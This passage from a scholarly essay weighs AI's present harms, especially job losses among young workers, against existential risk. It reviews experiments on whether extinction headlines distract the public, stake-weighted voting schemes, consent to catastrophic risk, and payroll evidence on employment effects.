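Most of these critics also make the factual claim that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to other harms. Mollick worries that if the panic about AI becomes a panic about everyone dying, people won't be able to talk about anything else.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the claim into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

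- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- politicians concentrate on laws for future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they typically played down the dangers. As for the second premise, attention is not always zero-sum, because someone who starts worrying about extinction may begin to notice other ways AI can go wrong.

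This reconstruction requires critics to show all four effects, when they need only one that draws attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some distraction could occur, for instance when executives push for self-regulation. The worry about conflicts of interest applies here too, because their coauthor Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

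### Five headlines about extinction

The best direct test of the distraction claim is a set of three online experiments with 10,800 participants. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) preregistered their hypotheses and recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

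One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

Hoes and Gilardi then asked the participants to rate existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on three measures: whether AI could cause the outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the main effects of the headlines about existential risk. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a result at least that strong, after a correction for the number of hypotheses.

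| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
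| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, but there is no sign that they made immediate harms seem less likely. In every group of the third experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction.

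The results for impact are less reassuring, because people in the second experiment who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This would make sense if losing a job seems less serious after reading about the end of the world. The adjusted p-value was slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment found no such effect, so the drop may have been due to chance, but we can't be sure from two conflicting results.

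Ratings are also limited as a test because a participant can give every harm a 10, while a legislature has to divide limited debating time among bills. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which force people to choose, but their article tests the distraction claim on the ratings. They measured what members of the public thought after reading five headlines in 2024, whereas the critics are mostly worried about budgets, laws and research funding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens in institutions.

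### Budgets and legislation

The evidence on institutions is less complete. Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. This diverted money from displaced workers only if they would otherwise have received some of it. The global poor are more likely to have lost funding. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone would buy anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". Swoboda and colleagues cite continued funding for AI ethics organisations as evidence against distraction, though those organisations might have received more without the talk of extinction.

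Swoboda and colleagues cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Both examples are weaker now, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and Newsom signed SB 53, a bill on catastrophic risk, later that year.

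Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act covers job losses, but this doesn't prove that catastrophic risk has distracted legislators from economic harm. *Regulating AI* (2026), which compared reports by US state committees on AI with research on how people interact with computers, found that legislators were paying little attention to the most extreme scenarios. None of the committee reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, compared with 48 percent of the research papers. The committees also gave little sustained attention to the devaluation of human effort, and fear of rogue AI is very unlikely to be the reason, since their reports never mentioned it. News coverage seems to have a similar focus. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that it emphasized tangible harms, including socioeconomic ones, more than academic research did.

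All of this research predates the alarm of September 2026, and nobody has yet measured how that alarm affected the way legislators spend their time. So far, there is good evidence against a general loss of public concern, but very little evidence on whether particular programmes for workers lost money or votes.

### How lost jobs could lead to catastrophe

The two sides might disagree less if present harms make a catastrophe more likely. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two ways that AI could end civilisation. The decisive hypothesis is that this happens through an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system turning the world's resources to its own purposes. The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

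Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, political resistance has weakened plans for a universal basic income, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake media and surveillance have destroyed public trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too distracted to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

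Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected. She cites Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can travel, but the world economy recovered from it. She also addresses the objection that nobody can track so many interacting harms, replying that governments could look for warning signs and thresholds, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

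Her scenario is coherent, but it doesn't show how likely such a collapse is, and she gives no probability. It is also hard to tell how much the lost jobs contribute, because a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even with full employment.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the more modest claim that existing AI can be a risk factor, something that may not be a catastrophe in itself but makes one more likely or harder to respond to. A war between great powers, for instance, could encourage countries to build more dangerous weapons. They argue that AI can intensify rivalry between states and spread misinformation, which could weaken the public response to a pandemic. The paper therefore gives people who worry about extinction a reason to care about misinformation, but much less reason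 to care about job loss, which is not one of its pathways.

Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that sudden mass unemployment could raise catastrophic risk by increasing the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI, provoking an authoritarian backlash that makes international cooperation harder, and raising tensions that could end in nuclear war.

In the running example, if sparing the 100,000 workers also cut the chance of catastrophe by just 1 in 390,000, that would double Programme J's value. To match Programme C, however, it would have to cut the chance by about 1 in 2,010, nearly as much as C does. It is hard to believe that losses to one worker in several thousand inhabitants could endanger a whole country that much. A link to catastrophe would be much easier to believe if AI eliminated 40 percent of all jobs.

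### Unrest as a route to a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred think mass unemployment could be dangerous, but they propose using it to build support for an international ban on advanced AI research. They build on an argument by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who suggest that preventing small AI accidents may be a mistake, because accidents could persuade the public to ban dangerous research. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a company can dismiss an accident as a fixable fault, and that a dangerous system might give no warning. They argue that widespread job loss is harder to explain away and would give unions and many small employers a reason to demand a ban.

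The plan works only if the shock is fast. When jobs disappear gradually, workers find other work or blame themselves, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that, in the short run, people who fear extinction might support faster automation and oppose labour protections, taxes on AI and a universal basic income. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. By that logic, campaigners should presumably oppose Senator Wyden's bill to extend unemployment benefits.

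They admit that the strategy is "at the very least, ethically dubious", but they defend it as better than allowing accidents. People generally consider it permissible to harm workers through automation, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. They also argue that slowing automation would be worse, because a ban on using AI at work would probably not last, research would continue in the meantime, and companies would release much more powerful systems all at once when the ban ended.

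The first defence doesn't fit the plan very well. Automation's long-run benefits are supposed to justify the harm to workers, but the plan aims to stop AI from advancing, which would give up many of those benefits. The plan also uses workers' suffering as a means to the ban, whereas an employer that automates its warehouse has no use for that suffering. The employer would be just as pleased if every worker found a better job the next day, but a campaign that relies on their anger would fail.

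The best reply is that preventing extinction would save the workers too. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 percent, a ban would eliminate it, and the strategy costs a worker $100,000 in lost support. At $13 million per statistical life (a figure meant for much smaller risks), the worker would benefit on balance if the strategy had more than about a 1 in 13 chance of success. That might justify asking workers to accept the loss. But Sterri and Skjelbred want one group to accelerate automation while another organises the people it harms, and they acknowledge that the strategy would undermine itself if it became publicly known. The organisers would therefore have to hide it from the workers, who couldn't agree to it without knowing about it.

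A union that campaigns for both unemployment benefits and a ban treats its members' losses as worth preventing for their own sake. Workers might also find it more persuasive, since they would have little reason to trust allies who had opposed their benefits. However, it would probably have less anger to draw on. Mills Rodrigo's reporting also suggests that many unions aren't ready to oppose the AI industry at all.

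### Choices that remain

Some measures could reduce both kinds of harm. Independent auditors can look for biased decisions and dangerous capabilities, and a slower rollout of AI would give workers time to retrain and researchers time to find faults. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI, together with a network of agencies that watch for damage in particular sectors and share what they find.

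But the overlap has limits. Policies that encourage employers to keep their staff won't stop someone from using AI to design a pathogen, and better laboratory security won't help workers who lose their jobs. In a technical example from Swoboda and colleagues, someone worried about present harms might want developers to remove bias and toxic material from training data, but someone worried about extinction might consider this ineffective.

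Immediate harms can also draw attention away from catastrophic risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that some writers warned during the Covid-19 pandemic that the emergency could displace concern about climate change and nuclear weapons. A wave of layoffs could likewise displace work on catastrophic risk, especially if voters want help before the next election. Even a regulator that accepts every link between the two harms has to decide whether its next engineer will test hiring software for bias or test whether a new model can help someone build a weapon.

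## The case for giving more say to those with more at stake

Whoever assigns that regulator's next engineer makes a choice for job applicants and for everyone a weapon might kill, probably without asking either group. The positions so far concern how much weight each group's interests should get, while another view concerns who should decide. It holds that people should have power over the decisions that affect them, and more power when they have more at stake. This has obvious appeal for displaced workers, since each has far more to lose from the choice between Programmes J and C than the average citizen does, but it helps them less than one might expect.

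### Who gets a say

The usual starting point is the all-affected principle, the view that people should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects their interests. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, introduce it with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. He acts alone, but his decision helps or harms people all over the world. Holding a vote among Texans first would do little to solve the problem, because most of the people affected live elsewhere.

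Most electorates are still defined by territory, though. The political theorist Goodin argues in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* that this made sense when people mostly dealt with their neighbours. In Japan just before Commodore Perry's fleet arrived in the 1850s, nearly everyone a Japanese law could affect lived in Japan. But distance only ever approximated how often, how deeply and how predictably people affect one another, and it now does so poorly. A company in San Francisco can release an AI model that people in Nairobi use the same day.

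A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say to everyone who has to obey a law. If a country voted on pausing AI research, the principle would give a say to the researchers who had to stop but not to the foreigners their systems might kill. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) find serious difficulties even in the principle's best version and suggest treating it as part of the all-affected principle.

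*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that the all-affected principle also denies a vote to anyone with no interest at stake. If having an interest at stake is what entitles someone to a vote, it isn't obvious why all votes should be equal.

### Power in proportion to stakes

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that power over any decision should be distributed in proportion to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the choice between options would affect their interests, not how strongly they feel about the issue. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes in national elections as a special case, because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal.

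Brighouse and Fleurbaey's first argument is about respect. Suppose a whole nation votes on where one village should put its school, with one vote each, and millions of people who will never see the school outvote the villagers. This procedure shows everyone equal respect, but only a little. Their second argument is about autonomy. A person should decide alone about matters that concern only her, such as what she believes, and they extend this to groups by giving more power to the members with more at stake. If everyone had an equal vote on everything, they would all be equally under one another's control. Finally, they argue, with the support of a theorem, that giving people votes in proportion to their stakes leads to better decisions.

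Markets tend to give less power to people with more at stake. When two people bargain, the one who can more easily walk away has the advantage, and *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024) notes that this is often the one with less at stake. A bookkeeper who needs her salary has little leverage over an employer who can buy software instead. The remedies it discusses include unemployment insurance, which makes it easier to refuse bad terms, unions, and the German system of giving workers a part in company decisions. By this reasoning, Senator Wyden's bill would increase workers' say as well as their incomes.

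### A theorem about weighted votes

Suppose voters are choosing between two options, x and y. Brighouse and Fleurbaey give each person, i, a vote with the weight

|f(Iᵢ(x)) − f(Iᵢ(y))|

Iᵢ(x) and Iᵢ(y) measure how well options x and y serve person i's interests, and the function f converts interests into moral value. If f is a straight line, a given gain counts the same no matter who receives it, but if f flattens out as it rises, the gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference matters, so someone who would gain from x has the same weight as someone who would lose as much.

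According to the theorem, if everyone votes for the option that serves their own interests, the weighted majority always picks the option with the larger sum of f(Iᵢ) over the whole population. This is because the votes for x add up to the total gain of the people who do better under x, and the votes for y add up to the total loss of everyone else under x. So x wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses, which is when x has the larger sum.

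Weighted majorities therefore can't produce cycles. Ordinary majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because a different group of people wins each vote. Weighted majorities rank options by their sums, and each option has only one sum, so A can't rank both above and below C. However, someone has to set new weights for every pair of options, since a person may care enormously about A versus B and hardly at all about B versus C.

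Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that an official who knew everyone's stakes would still need to hold a vote, because stakes show how much a decision matters to people but not which option they prefer. That argument is fair when a town is deciding whether to build a dam, but it is weaker for J and C, where anyone can see which programme would benefit each person more.

### How the country would vote

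J is worth $100,000 to each displaced worker and C is worth $6,500, so a worker's stake in the choice is $93,500. Everyone else gets nothing from J and $6,500 from C, so their stake is $6,500. If f is a straight line and interests are measured in dollars, a worker's vote weighs about 14 times as much as another citizen's.

But there are only 100,000 workers, and together they hold about 0.5 percent of the total weight. To win the vote for J, they would need support from about 149.2 million of the other 299.9 million citizens, compared with 149.9 million if all votes were equal. The extra weight reduces the number of other supporters they need by fewer than 700,000.

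The workers' position improves quickly if C achieves less.

| Cut in risk from C | Value of C to each person | Weight of a worker's vote, compared with another citizen's | Workers' share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | $6,500 | 14 times | 0.5 percent |
| 1 in 100,000 | $130 | 770 times | 20 percent |
| 1 in 390,000 | $33 | 3,000 times | 50 percent |
| 1 in 1 million | $13 | 7,700 times | 72 percent |

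In the last row, an equal vote would let 299.9 million people gain $13 each while 100,000 people went without $100,000 each. Weighted votes prevent this, and one of the rule's main attractions is that it protects minorities from majorities with little at stake.

The workers reach half the votes at 1 in 390,000, where the two programmes have equal total value, because the theorem guarantees that the weighted vote follows the total. So proportional say doesn't help someone who thinks the strongest individual claim should win. With enough football viewers, Jones, the man in Scanlon's transmitter room, would lose a weighted vote on his own rescue. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think individual rights follow from proportionality, because nobody else has a stake in, for example, what a person believes. But the viewers have a small stake in Jones's rescue, so he needs a right that doesn't depend on how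 many of them there are.

### Whoever sets the probability

The workers' losses are the same in every row of the table, but their share of the votes ranges from 0.5 percent to 72 percent depending on the estimate of what C would achieve. Experts' estimates of the risk from AI differ by orders of magnitude, so whoever chooses the official estimate also determines who controls the decision.

This is awkward for Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who don't want experts to have extra votes. They reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes, because someone who knows whether a policy will work may not understand other people's interests or want to promote them. In their view, experts should affect the result only by offering reasons that voters accept. But a committee that sets the probability can change the result without persuading any voters.

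It is also unclear who should sit on the committee. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to studying existential risk doesn't represent most people's values and suits the interests of elites who help to create the danger. But letting people report their own stakes would be worse because, as Goodin warns, they would exaggerate to get more votes. Someone who claimed that C would cut their risk of death by 1 in 20 would have a stake of $650,000, and 100 times the vote of a citizen who accepted the official figure.

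Some proposals avoid an official measure of stakes. Heyd (2002) proposes a two-stage vote, in which citizens first decide how much weight to give particular groups and then vote on the issue. This would make the weights more legitimate, but if the first stage gives everyone an equal vote, a selfish majority can refuse to give displaced workers any extra weight.

Another possibility is liquid democracy, in which people can vote themselves or pass their vote to someone else. *Proportionality in Liquid Democracy and Representative Democracy* (Ade, Michelini and Vigiani, 2022) proves in a formal model that liquid democracy gives more weight to those with higher stakes, whereas electing representatives doesn't. This could work well for a factory closure, since people in other towns might be happy to leave the matter to those who know it, but it is less promising when everyone's life is at risk.

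Tanasoca (2025), in *Proportionality in its place*, would keep votes equal and ask voters to do the weighting themselves. Citizens would press their own claims, but before voting they would also weigh everyone's claims as judges, according to how much the decision affects each person. But displaced workers would have to rely on millions of strangers to judge fairly, and each stranger would still have to decide whether to add up claims or compare them one at a time.

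### Equal totals or separate decisions

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend "independent proportionality", under which a person's weight in each decision depends only on how much it affects her compared with everyone else, regardless of her votes in other decisions. They imagine three people facing three decisions. Each decision matters enormously to a different person and slightly to the other two, who oppose what she wants. Each person would lose the decision she cares about most if votes were equal, but would win it if votes were proportional to stakes.

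So far this agrees with Brighouse and Fleurbaey, but Angell and Huseby object to using f to give extra votes to the worse off. Citizens disagree about what justice requires, and giving some of them extra votes on these grounds would settle the matter before they vote on it. The policy might also backfire, since disadvantaged people could use their extra votes to elect someone who made them poorer, and would then receive even more votes at the next election.

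They also claim that under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's rule, two equally well-off people have equal stakes even if a decision matters much more to one of them. That doesn't fit the theorem, which bases weight on the difference between the options. The worry about settling justice in advance is harder to answer. Even choosing a straight-line f means taking a position on justice, because it treats a dollar as equally important to everyone.

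Goodin and Tanasoca (2014), in *Double Voting*, object to dual citizens voting in two countries because they want everyone to have equal power over the world through voting. As Angell and Huseby describe their view, each person should get the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. A displaced worker could put all of hers into the vote on J and C. She would outweigh another citizen 14 to 1 only if that citizen put 7 percent of their total into it, which seems a small share for a decision about survival.

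Angell and Huseby think that giving everyone equal total power ignores why people want votes. Suppose Albert votes in France and Brita votes in Sweden, and both fall in love with people in Australia. Australian border rules now matter equally to them. But France is more powerful than Sweden, so Albert already has more influence over the world, and under this rule his vote in Australia would have to count for less than Brita's. The rule also disadvantages someone hurt by many decisions at once, because she has to divide the same power among more decisions.

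Goodin offers a simpler defence of equal votes. A legislature deals with many issues, and people who have little at stake in one often have more at stake in another, so their stakes may roughly balance. This defence doesn't work for single-purpose bodies, such as a water board, where he thinks votes in proportion to stakes might be necessary. An agency that regulated only AI would be similar, since a translator may have more at stake than a plumber in most of what it does.

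Extra votes also have to be enough to affect decisions. Suppose three members of the agency's board have two votes each and a trade union has one. Any two of those three members have a majority, with four of the seven votes, so the union's vote can never change the result.

### One decision, two electorates

The all-affected principle supports a local electorate when a town's main employer closes, because residents bear most of the loss, and a worldwide electorate when a catastrophe could kill people everywhere. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept both conclusions and believe their principle calls for some kind of world government. Goodin would add a higher tier of government with limited powers, giving everyone one vote on matters that cross borders and leaving local matters to local authorities.

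These tiers are harder to separate when one decision involves both kinds of harm. Imagine a computing centre that supports 5,000 jobs in one town. Closing it would cost each worker $100,000 in wages, but running it creates a 1 in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. If a statistical life is valued at $13 million, the risk is equivalent to a loss of $13 per person, or $104 billion in all, compared with $500 million in lost wages. A vote limited to the town would leave out more than 99 percent of the stakes. If everyone in the world voted, with votes weighted by stake, the workers would hold about 0.5 percent of the vote. They would have a majority only if the risk were below about 1 in 208 million.

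The higher tier could decide how much risk the centre may create, and the town could decide what to do with the site and how to spend any compensation. But the town still couldn't stop the closure, so it matters a lot whether the compensation arrives.

Proportional votes give the workers almost no chance of stopping C, but a good chance of winning compensation. Suppose the country in the running example has chosen C and now votes on whether to compensate the displaced workers with a tax of about $33 per person. In an equal vote, taxpayers who considered only their own money would defeat the plan by 3,000 to 1. In a weighted vote with a straight-line f, the result is an exact tie, because the workers' total gain equals everyone else's total loss. If f gives even slightly more weight to people who are worse off, and the workers are poorer than the average taxpayer, the plan passes.

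No worldwide electorate exists. About 96 percent of people live outside the United States, so an American vote on an extinction risk would exclude nearly everyone whose life was at stake, however carefully officials weighted the votes.

### Children and future people

Some people can't vote because they are too young, seriously disabled or not yet born. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would still have trustees represent their interests in proportion to their stakes. The best trustee is whoever is most likely to take proper account of the person's interests. For decisions about a child's bedtime, that is a parent. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that parents have special insight into a child's long-term political interests, so they wouldn't give parents extra votes in general elections. They would entrust the interests of future generations to the electorate as a whole.

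This could overwhelm everyone else's stakes if C's catastrophe threatened the whole species. By Bostrom's estimate of ten quadrillion future lives, each of the country's 300 million inhabitants would hold votes for about 33 million people not yet born. The difference in voting power between a displaced worker and anyone else would almost disappear, and any conscientious trustee would vote for safety, however small the reduction in risk.

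In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, the philosopher Tännsjö argues that people in the far future should have no trustees. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, everyone alive will owe their existence to it, so they can't complain that it made them worse off. This holds even if the policy was careless disposal of nuclear waste that lowers their quality of life. Someone who never exists because humanity dies out isn't affected either.

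Trustees would also struggle to know how to vote. Tännsjö imagines one policy that leads to ten billion very happy people and another that leads to eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. Whichever group comes to exist will be glad that it did, so its trustees would approve of whichever policy was chosen. If trustees cast one vote for each possible person in both groups, the eleven billion would win.

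Tännsjö thinks that when voters make decisions about the far future, they should try to work out what is morally right instead of registering their interests. Condorcet's jury theorem gives some reason to trust their judgment. If voters judge independently and are each right more often than not, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. If three voters are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority will be right about 65 percent of the time. But this doesn't justify giving displaced workers extra votes on extinction, because having more to lose doesn't make someone a better judge of what is right, and might make them a worse one.

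Tännsjö's argument matters much less for people already alive, including children, whose interests a trustee can protect in the ordinary way. Everyone in the original Programme C is already alive.

### Equal status

Many people value "one person, one vote" because it treats nobody as inferior. In *Why Egalitarian Distributive Justice Needs Equal Suffrage*, Li (2022) examines whether equal moral standing requires equal votes, and challenges philosophers who deny that it does. One of them, Steven Wall, argues that even a plural voting scheme like Mill's is consistent with equal standing.

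Brighouse and Fleurbaey could reply that having a small stake in a decision doesn't imply low status. People don't feel insulted when they have no vote at a school their children don't attend. This is convincing for a school, but a national ballot that counted most citizens' votes at a fourteenth of a displaced worker's would be harder to explain. Brighouse and Fleurbaey refuse to rank ordinary adults' votes by moral competence, partly because being publicly ranked low would hurt people's standing.

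They also point out that low turnout can have some of the same effect as unequal votes. If 60 percent of citizens care only slightly about an issue and 40 percent care a great deal, the minority wins when all of its members vote and fewer than two-thirds of the majority do. Displaced workers couldn't count on this, because J would win an equal vote only if fewer than 1 in 3,000 of the other citizens turned out.

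### Votes for the rich

If financial losses count as stakes, wealthy people could end up with enormous voting power. If a pause on AI research would cost an investor $1 billion and a worker $100,000, the investor's stake in dollars would be 10,000 times the worker's.

Angell and Huseby judge the strength of an interest by how much it bears on a person's control over their own life, not by the amount of money at stake. A small group of poor people who might lose a site important to their way of life could therefore have a stronger interest than a billionaire protecting an investment. Angell and Huseby accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people, as would anyone else with many or strong interests.

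Brighouse and Fleurbaey's f can produce a similar result. Suppose f counts each doubling of wealth equally, the investor's wealth falls from $10 billion to $9 billion, and the worker's falls from $150,000 to $50,000. The worker's vote then weighs about ten times as much as the investor's. If f were linear, the investor's vote would weigh 10,000 times as much as the worker's. The choice of f therefore changes the ratio between their votes by a factor of about 100,000, which makes it at least as political as the choice of probability.

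Wealth can also affect how many votes people get through the value of a statistical life, which is lower for poor people because they have less money to spend on safety. In a worldwide vote, a country that used a tenth of the American figure would get a tenth of the votes per person for the same risk of death. Using one figure for everyone avoids this.

### Consent and vetoes

A proportional vote can still leave someone facing a lethal risk that they voted against. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks readers to imagine sitting in a taxi with their family as a bridge starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Most passengers would refuse. Häggström complains that AI companies, unlike the driver, haven't asked the billions of people whose lives they may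 be risking.

Medicine handles this with informed consent, under which a patient can refuse treatment. Häggström cites Sven Ove Hansson's objection to extending the idea to large engineering projects: no project that affected many people would go ahead if everyone could refuse, and without the right to refuse there is no informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Tech companies could hardly supply this consent themselves. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal argue that these companies may improve accountability and transparency, but currently lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic.

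People would also disagree about how much risk to accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction someone would tolerate for the sake of continued AI development, and put his own at 2 percent. If everyone had a veto, the most cautious person in the world would set the limit, while equal votes would put it close to the middle of public opinion. Either way, as Häggström warns, permission for one release can't cover all the others, because the risks add up.

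A veto makes more sense against a company that creates a new danger than against a government dealing with an existing one. In the running example, neither programme removes the danger, so someone with a right to refuse any lethal risk could block both. That would leave the original risk in place and help nobody. Blocking a company's new model might remove the danger, if no rival releases a similar one. But a patient waiting for a drug that the model might discover could object that the veto puts her life at risk without her consent.

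## How likely, how lasting and how reparable the two harms are

In the running example, the government knows that 100,000 workers have each lost $100,000 and that Programme C would cut the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 2,000. A real government would have to estimate both the losses and the reduction in risk. Payroll records help in estimating the losses, although they rarely show why someone is out of work. The evidence for the reduction in risk is mostly expert opinion.

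### Young people whom nobody hires

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the ADP data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how exposed their tasks are to automation by language models. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so growth was slightly slower in those occupations, with no sign of widespread job loss.

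Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the rest, so employment in the exposed group is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young workers fell behind mostly because employers hired fewer of them, not because employers dismissed more. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

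Programme J prevents a different kind of loss. Its workers know who they are and what they have lost, but a graduate whom nobody hires usually can't tell whether AI is the reason. In that respect she is more like the unidentified people whom Programme C might save. She may also get nothing from longer unemployment benefits, because American unemployment insurance generally requires a recent work history.

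Government records show a similar pattern. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the most exposed industries and states over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) scored each college major's exposure by the jobs its graduates usually took before chatbots became common. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because some moved to lower-paying sectors.

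Studies in Europe find milder effects. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues) finds that French employers cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in exposed occupations, but also ended fewer contracts. It also finds that firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms do. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked Danish surveys about chatbot use to official employment records and ruled out effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

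### Whether AI is the cause

Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in the most exposed American occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. They think employment fell later because firms had already stopped replacing people who left. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment to monetary policy.

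Young workers in these jobs have also suffered in ordinary recessions. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) compared the recent decline with those around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, using the same ranking of industries. Relative to older workers and less exposed industries, young people's employment fell by about 16 percent this time, compared with 15 and 18 percent around the earlier recessions. But exposed industries also lost older workers in both recessions, and there is no clear sign of that now.

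Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have measured the effect of AI. In one comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but allowing for education halved the gap to 9 points. That reduction could mean that something else hurt graduates, or that AI hurts graduates because it does the kind of work they trained for. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which supports an AI effect.

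The unemployment figures are even harder to reconcile. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, because people take longer to find new jobs. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that on its measure of exposure, unemployment rose slightly less in the most exposed occupations (0.77 percentage points) than in the least exposed (0.85 points). The Dallas Fed also found fewer young people in exposed jobs, but attributed this to fewer people entering work from outside the labour force, not to unemployed people taking longer to find jobs.

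Fairlie and Wu looked at June, July and August 2026, when they thought an effect on new graduates might first become visible (*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, 2026). Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 didn't rise significantly compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate but didn't change the result. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings about exposed majors, since a graduate who settles for a worse job still counts as employed.

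Even where AI seems to matter, it explains only part of the weak job market. In *Aggregate or Structural* (2026), Borovičková and Macaluso studied why Americans have been leaving unemployment more slowly since mid-2023. The slowdown was largest for workers in occupations highly exposed to AI who had strong ties to the labour market, but they account for at most a third of the total slowdown. Less exposed workers account for about half. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* links about 45 percent of the fall in the employment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds to demand for AI jobs, but it measures that demand by counting job postings that ask for AI skills, which doesn't measure automation.

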